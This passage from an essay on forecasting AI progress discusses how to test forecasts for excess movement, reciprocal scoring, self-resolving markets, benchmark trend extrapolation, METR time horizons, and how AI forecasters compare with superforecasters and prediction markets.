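Half of all sequences start with heads and half with tails, so the average is 0.1875, as expected.

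A forecaster who keeps swinging between 30% and 60% without becoming any surer will soon show too much movement, measured as the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a sound forecaster has at most a 5% chance of exceeding a total movement of 2.69, and they think the true limit is about 1.31. Exceeding even 1.31 would take 33 swings of 20 points.

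Metaculus's quartiles allow a rough version of this test for AGI. Straight lines drawn between them put the chance of the first general AI before mid-April 2030 at about 50% around early 2025, 33% in late October 2025, 32% in the spring figures, 44% in the figures from around July 2026, and 50% in late 2026. The squared changes add up to 0.047, while uncertainty has not fallen, because the forecast is back where it began. That is some excess movement, but it is small compared with the total of 0.25 that a sound forecast starting at 50% would average by the time the question resolves.

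This test is much worse at detecting under-reaction, which is what people suspect in AI forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If he has a 50% chance of winning with 24 weeks to go, the risk of a gaffe is about 2.8% a week. Each week without a gaffe raises his chance slightly, by 1.5 points at first, while a gaffe would cut it to zero. The forecast has a 97% chance of rising next week, but its average change is zero, so it is sound. If he wins, it will have climbed from 50% to 100% in small steps, with a total movement of only about 0.01. A forecast of AGI by a fixed date could rise in the same way if the main risk was a rare shock, such as a war that cut off the supply of chips.

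A single sequence of forecasts therefore can't fail the test by moving too little. To detect too little movement, an analyst needs many questions that don't depend on the same trend. The test also doesn't apply directly to median dates. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, but forecasts of dates or quantities have no such limits, so large swings in them may be reasonable.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. These forecasts moved too much, whereas the usual complaint about AI forecasts is that they move too little. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) offer a possible explanation for both in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. In an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, they found that people overreacted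 to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. A crowd with the same habit would respond too much to rumours about the next AI model and too little to a result like Minerva's.

LEAP provides a cleaner comparison over time because the same people answer again. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by that much, so most of the individual changes don't look like a shared response to news.

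### Scoring forecasters against each other

Another way to score forecasts early is to compare them with other people's forecasts instead of with the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into separate groups, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. The organiser can pay as soon as everyone has answered, even if the question is about the next century.

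Forecasters who believe that the other group is skilled and hard-working should report their own best estimate, because careful people will probably reach a similar one. But a group could agree on an answer that takes little work. In an example by Karger and colleagues, three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century, and they win only if their answers match. They could all say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If the other two know that one of them always does the modelling, and expect it to lead everyone to the same figure, they can win only by doing it too.

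To test whether the method reduces accuracy, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people forecast ten outcomes in June 2021, including oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. They randomly divided the participants into three groups, each with a different way to win $100. They also recruited 17 superforecasters, who competed on accuracy. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so lower is better.

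| How participants could win | Error of median forecasts | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Coming closest to the outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Coming closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters, competing on accuracy | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the first measure, predicting the panel worked as well as predicting the outcomes. On the second, it did slightly worse but still clearly better than the lottery. The two groups with an incentive spent similar amounts of time on the survey.

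However, the outcomes were less than four weeks away, and the superforecasters knew the organisers would check their own answers against what happened. If two groups predict each other's forecasts of AGI, neither faces such a check. In a second study, two teams of a dozen forecasters estimated how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. Their answers converged, but the method rewards people for agreeing, and nobody can observe how many would have died under policies the country didn't adopt.

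The main danger of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards errors that everyone shares. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize as reporting a weighted average of their own estimate and the answer they expect from others. They assume that each person's information is unbiased and independent, so the two numbers should be the same. Suppose instead that Kim gives AGI a 40% chance by 2035 but expects the other group to say 15%. If Kim cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, Kim will say about 21%. If Kim cares only about the prize, Kim will say 15%, and the organiser will see two groups in close agreement.

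In the 2022 XPT, a participant who had seen Minerva's result and guessed that the superforecasters hadn't could have earned more under reciprocal scoring by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But sharing the article doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistaken assumption about it.

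Comparing people with their peers may be more useful for choosing forecasters than for deciding what is true. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* points out that luck in how events turn out makes ordinary accuracy scores a noisy measure of skill, and that comparing a person's forecasts with the crowd's combined forecast avoids this noise. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include such comparisons among their methods for finding skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve. But a person who is right when the crowd is wrong will score poorly, so these measures need at least occasional checks against real outcomes.

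### Markets that pay out on their own price

A self-resolving market pays traders before the outcome is known. Traders report probabilities one after another, and after each report there is a small chance that the market closes. When it does, the organiser treats the last report as if it were the answer and pays earlier traders for moving the market's probability closer to it.

If a trader moves the price from 20% to 35% and the last report is 40%, a Brier-style rule pays the trader the old price's squared error against that report minus the new price's, which is 0.20² − 0.05², or 0.0375. If the last report is 20%, the trader loses 0.0225. Since traders don't know when the market will close, each has a reason to enter information that later traders will find convincing. The last few traders can't be scored this way because too few reports follow theirs, so the organiser can pay them a fixed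 fee.

Such a market could close within weeks, avoiding the ten-year wait that distorts prices in ordinary markets. But it works only if later traders bring their own information and report it honestly. If everyone expects the last report to be 20%, nobody gains by moving the price to 40%, even if the evidence supports it. A wealthy trader might also push the price in one direction and hope that others follow. Traders who are wrong together eventually lose money in an ordinary market, when the real outcome is known, but they don't in this one.

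### Letting people's opinions settle the question

A question about AGI can also be settled by people's later opinions instead of a test. In spring 2026, LEAP asked its panelists how likely it was that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave about 80%, with a median date of 2047.

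The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Including that chance lowers the probability of agreement by 2050 to about 40% and moves the median to around 2057. At about the same time, Metaculus's median for its harder question was February 2033. The gap is partly due to the questions' different definitions, and LEAP's question also requires most of a panel to agree that AI has met its definition.

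A panel vote can take account of evidence that nobody foresaw and doesn't depend on a benchmark staying in use. But someone has to keep the panel going for decades, and people who join later may hold different views about what counts as AGI. The XPT question on whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists depends on a single judge. It would be easy to settle, but he might call something AGI that most researchers don't, or avoid the term.

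Forecasts of opinions are also easy to misread, as a dispute over LEAP showed in November 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose that scenario in 2030, as Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure of it.

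titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separated three questions that the report had mixed up. The answers below are for someone who thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. In the second row, this person gives the panel a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. In the third, they expect 90% or 20% of panelists to choose it.

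| Question | Correct answer for this person |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36% |
| What percentage of panelists will choose "rapid"? | 36% if the survey scores squared errors, 20% if it scores plain distance |

The institute had asked the third question, summarised it as the second in a footnote, and reported the answers as if it had asked the first. After the criticism, it changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". This describes the question correctly but doesn't establish how respondents understood it. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

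The institute defended the format because it can score a forecast of a vote even if people in 2030 disagree about whether progress was rapid. It also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings. titotal agreed that scoreable questions are valuable but recommended asking for the probability directly as well. That seems right, because two people who disagree about AI can give the same forecast of the vote if one trusts the panel and the other thinks it will answer at random.

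### Using nearer questions as evidence

Forecasters can also look for an indicator, an earlier event that is more likely if the later one is going to happen. They should decide in advance how much each result would change their forecast of the later event.

METR's time horizon could serve as an indicator for LEAP's AGI question. The LEAP experts' figures imply about a 20% chance that most of the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. Suppose a forecaster starts from that 20% and considers whether an AI will reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2028. The forecaster thinks this has an 80% chance if the panel is going to agree by 2039, and a 45% chance if it isn't. Overall, the indicator then has a 52% chance, which fits the median superforecaster's expectation that AI will reach eight hours in 2028. By Bayes' rule, the distant forecast after a Yes should be

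(0.80 × 0.20) / (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.45 × 0.80) = 0.16 / 0.52 = 31%

After a No, the forecast should fall to 0.04/0.48, or about 8%. The average of the two updated forecasts, weighted by the chances of a Yes and a No, is the original 20%, as it should be for a sound forecast.

The distant forecast should change before the end of 2028 if new evidence changes the chance of a Yes. If new METR results raise that chance from 52% to 75%, the distant forecast should rise to about 25%, provided the news matters only through the indicator. A forecaster who wrote these numbers down in 2026 and then raises the distant forecast only from 20% to 22% after a Yes has either under-reacted or changed their mind about what the indicator means. Writing the numbers down in advance makes under-reaction much easier to detect than a run of earlier dates does.

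Augenblick and Rabin's measure can also help choose between indicators. The initial uncertainty about the distant event is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the last column shows how much of it each indicator would remove on average. The second and third indicators are hypothetical, as are all the probabilities.

| Indicator by the end of 2028 | Chance if the panel will agree by 2039 | Chance if it won't | Forecast after Yes | Forecast after No | Uncertainty removed |
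|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour METR time horizon | 80% | 45% | 31% | 8% | 8% |
| A new record on a popular coding benchmark | 95% | 85% | 22% | 8% | 1% |
| A large insurer runs its whole claims department with AI | 15% | 1% | 79% | 18% | 9% |

The coding record is so likely in either case that a Yes would provide almost no information. The insurer probably won't automate its department by then, but a Yes would change the forecast so much that this indicator is still slightly more informative than METR's.

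Related indicators, like the signs that Newsom would veto SB 1047, don't count as separate evidence. If an AI reaches the eight-hour horizon and another time-horizon test gives a similar result, counting both at full strength would raise the forecast from 20% to 44%. But if the second result, given the first, is only 1.1 times as likely when the panel is going to agree as when it isn't, the forecast should be 33%.

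The pair of conditional probabilities is the weakest part of the method, because nobody has seen AGI arrive. One way to estimate them is to ask conditional questions, such as how likely AGI is by 2039 if AI reaches the eight-hour horizon by 2028. Alexander notes that prediction markets have been slow to offer these questions, partly because they have to refund traders when the condition isn't met. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose using reciprocal scoring to judge how much the answer to a nearer question would reveal about a distant one, though that brings back the risk that forecasters share the same errors.

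Predicting an indicator well also doesn't prove that someone is right about the distant event. XPT participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on risks by 2100. Two people who both expect the eight-hour horizon may also disagree about what it means. Someone who thinks METR's software tasks have little to do with most office work might give the indicator a 60% chance if the panel will agree by 2039 and a 55% chance if it won't. A Yes would then raise their forecast that the panel will agree from 20% to only 21%, so the two would learn more from an indicator about office work.

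## Comparing the crowd with trend lines and AI forecasters

A reader who doubts a community prediction can extend the past trend or ask an AI system for a forecast. The trend is worth checking first because it takes a few minutes and because, in the XPT, a simple trend rule did at least as well as the individual forecasters.

### Extending a benchmark score

Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 5% a year ago and is 10% today. A straight line in percentage points adds five points a year. The alternative is a straight line in log-odds, which gives the S-curve described earlier. For a score *p*, written as a fraction, the log-odds are

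*x* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The score rose from −2.94 to −2.20 on the log-odds scale, a gain of about 0.75. The log-odds line adds the same amount every year, and *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) converts the result back into a score.

| Years from now | Line in percentage points | Log-odds | Line in log-odds, as a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −2.20 | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | −1.45 | 19% |
| 2 | 20% | −0.70 | 33% |
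| 3 | 25% | 0.04 | 51% |
| 5 | 35% | 1.54 | 82% |

A crowd that expects 30% in three years is therefore more optimistic than one line and much more pessimistic than the other. Log-odds are usually the better default while scores are low, but small errors in the early scores can change the projection a lot. If last year's score had been 6%, the three-year projection would be 37%, and if it had been 4%, the projection would be 68%. On a test with 100 problems, either change would take only one problem, so it is best to fit the line to as many past scores as possible.

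The line in percentage points eventually passes 100%, which is impossible. The log-odds line stays below 100%, but it may approach that limit too fast if some problems are faulty or much harder than the rest. On SWE-bench Verified, some of the AI Digest's forecasters argued that scores climb quickly on the steep part of the S-curve, and predicted about 90% for the end of 2025. To reach 90% from the starting score of 72%, the odds of solving a problem had to grow 3.5-fold. They grew about 1.6-fold, which brought the score to 80.9%. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems explain the shortfall, because perhaps 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty and 87% had been solved by at least one model.

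A new kind of system can make either trend line's forecasts wrong. When o3 raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, the odds of a correct answer rose about 15-fold at once, an increase that would take more than three and a half years at the pace in the table. No line fitted to earlier scores would have predicted that jump, and a line fitted mainly to the jump would have risen far too fast.

### A change of pace in METR's time horizon

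METR's time horizon has no maximum, so analysts count doublings instead of using log-odds. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon at a 50% success rate was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case a faster recent pace continued, and put the 80th percentile at about 40 hours.

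METR measured the next leading model, released two and a half months after the last one, at about 12 hours. It had few tasks long enough to test the model, so the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A line through just those two models implies a doubling every two months, which would give almost 400 hours after ten more months.

METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Starting from five hours in mid-January, two doublings a year would give 16 hours by the November update, and a doubling every 3.6 months would give 36. The faster rate fits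 much better, though METR presumably estimated it partly from the same models. METR also added much longer tasks, so the new figures don't come from quite the same test as the old ones.

The pace may be changing again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, the log-odds line in the table would reach 91% in three years instead of 51%, and the plausible range of speeds would give 67% to 99%. But if last year's gain already included some of the acceleration, doubling the slope would count that part twice.

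### AI systems against superforecasters

ForecastBench gives forecasters 500 questions a round. Half come from data series such as share prices, and half from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to assess their reasoning. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions.

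The test of whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the values were 0.14 to 0.16. None of these differences from the superforecasters is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the systems were equally accurate.

The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. Thirty-nine superforecasters made them in a single round in July 2024, and the AI systems have mostly answered different, later questions. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare the two groups, but acknowledges that the adjustment gets less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

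Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are normally central to their method. This is a good reason not to conclude that AI matches a working team of superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells such teams' forecasts, also complains that some platform questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are too easy to answer from databases.

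Its most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the price on each platform question, and GPT-4.5's answers correlated with those prices at 0.994. But the superforecasters saw the prices too, and copying can't explain the top scores. Dominus calculates that someone who repeated every price would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, where higher is better, while the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6.

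Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price they were shown, so they would have done better to copy it. None beat the price by enough to rule out luck across so many tests. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a similar limit for another system, which matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but was slightly less accurate than the market on 1,610 harder questions. An AI forecast that differs from a busy market's price is therefore weak evidence that the price is wrong, unless the system has a record of beating such prices.

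Metaculus avoids the old baseline by having people and bots answer the same new questions in its FutureEval contests, with the people's forecasts hidden from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). On this logarithmic scale, 0.26 points is about the difference between giving 70.2% and 70% to something that happens.

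| Contest | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots have clearly caught up since 2025, but the change between spring and summer could easily be luck. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer. Results elsewhere are just as close. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone. De Neufville works with Preseen, one of the companies competing in the Cup.

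### Whether the skill extends to questions about AI

These contests offer little direct evidence about forecasting AI progress. All the questions in the spring contest resolved within about five months, and AI was only one of 17 subjects. Metaculus broke down the results by question type rather than by subject. The bots did better than the professionals on numeric questions and worse on yes-or-no questions, but the samples were small.

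The largest set of results on AI questions alone comes from Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They turned 4,760 scientific advances, including 1,141 in AI, into questions for six models. The models did about as well as a coin toss at predicting whether an advance would happen, in every field. They were better at predicting when advances would happen in AI than in most other fields. Their average timing score for AI matched that of a forecaster who is always off by about seven months, compared with 13 months for biology and 16 for chemistry.

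All six models tended to give dates that were too late. GPT-5.4's median error was six and a half months. This resembles the underestimation in human forecasts of AI, but part of the error comes from the selection effect that makes settled date questions misleading, because the test included only advances that had already happened by March 2026.

One question that the researchers asked in advance doesn't have this problem. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer, was 79.6%, and the models were asked to predict when it would reach 83%. The score reached 83% in May, earlier than any model had predicted. AI forecasters also gave low odds to a Millennium Prize solution in 2026. Both misses suggest that AI forecasters, like people, underestimate AI progress, but two questions are too few to measure the bias.

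People did better than GPT-4o when Wu and colleagues gave both the same background material on 100 AI advances. They answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the model. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and the people answered after the events had happened. The researchers told them to skip anything they recognised, but some may have partly remembered the results.

Both a crowd and a trend line have been used to forecast AI's own forecasting ability. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend in ForecastBench scores and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that LEAP's median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028. AI probably reached parity by July 2026, four months earlier than the trend line projected. The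 superforecasters may still be right, because they forecast a clear win rather than parity.

### A crowd with many bots

Bots can also join the crowd. They can answer every question on a site and update their forecasts whenever there is news, which would help most on the long-range questions that people abandon. But if Metaculus's formula weighted their forecasts like everyone else's, frequent updates would also give them a lot of influence. In a crowd of 100, 13 bots that updated every day would nearly always have the 13 most recent forecasts and about 53% of the weight. The community prediction would then fall within the range of the bots' forecasts, whatever the 87 people predicted.

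That matters more because the bots tend to make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the formula given earlier for related questions, forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to at most 1.3 independent ones, however many there are. With a correlation of 0.2, the limit is five.

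The 0.77 probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would miss every outcome by the same amount. Estimates of fixed quantities don't have this problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 small models on such estimates had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures that limit the effect of extreme answers. So the models do seem to share many mistakes.

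Choosing bots from different companies may reduce shared errors only a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but so do more accurate models, which bot owners would want to use. The study of small models found no clear difference between model families.

Pooling forecasts from a few good bots helps. In the spring contest, the best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Teams of 30 or more did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Weak bots probably explain much of that drop, so a platform that lets anyone add bots would need to weight them by their record.

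People may also copy AI forecasts into the crowd themselves. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for this on 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared. Community predictions moved slightly towards the models' later forecasts, but their movement towards the true outcomes could explain all of that shift. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after February 1, 2023, when few people could have formed the habit of consulting a chatbot, so it provides almost no evidence about crowds in 2026.

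### When the crowd, the trend and an AI forecast disagree

In the earlier example, the best score on the benchmark is 10%. Suppose forecasters estimate the chance that it will reach 50% within three years. The crowd gives a 20% chance and an AI forecaster gives 25%, while the log-odds line projects a score of 51% at the end of that period.

1. **Check that all three concern the same outcome.** METR's working-week figure can't be compared with LEAP's forecast of the horizon at an 80% success rate. A benchmark trend may also say little about jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.
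2. **Compare the dates.** If a new model has raised the score since most of the crowd answered, look only at newer forecasts. Make sure the AI system has the latest score too.
3. **Turn the trend into a probability.** Fit the line from several starting dates and see how far similar lines have missed in the past. If three-year misses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds, the line gives a 52% chance of reaching 50% and a 16% chance of reaching 70%.
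4. **Find out whether the AI forecast is independent.** Ask again without showing the system the crowd's number, and block it from searching for that number. Suppose it now says 35%. The earlier 25% was then partly an echo of the crowd.
5. **Look for the reason behind the gap.** If forecasters' comments point to a specific obstacle, such as developers no longer reporting the score, stay close to the crowd. If they only say that fast growth has to slow down, lean towards the trend. For a new law or a prize there may be no trend, and a base rate has to take its place.
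6. **Combine what is left.** Averaging the log-odds, with half the weight on the trend and a quarter each on the crowd and the AI forecast, gives 39%. Equal weights give 34%, so the exact weights matter less than whether the obstacle in step 5 is real.
7. **Decide now what would change the answer.** After one year the two lines in the table are only four points apart, at 15% and 19%, which is too close to tell apart on a test with 100 problems. After two years they are at 20% and 33%, and a score near either one would be a good reason to move the forecast.
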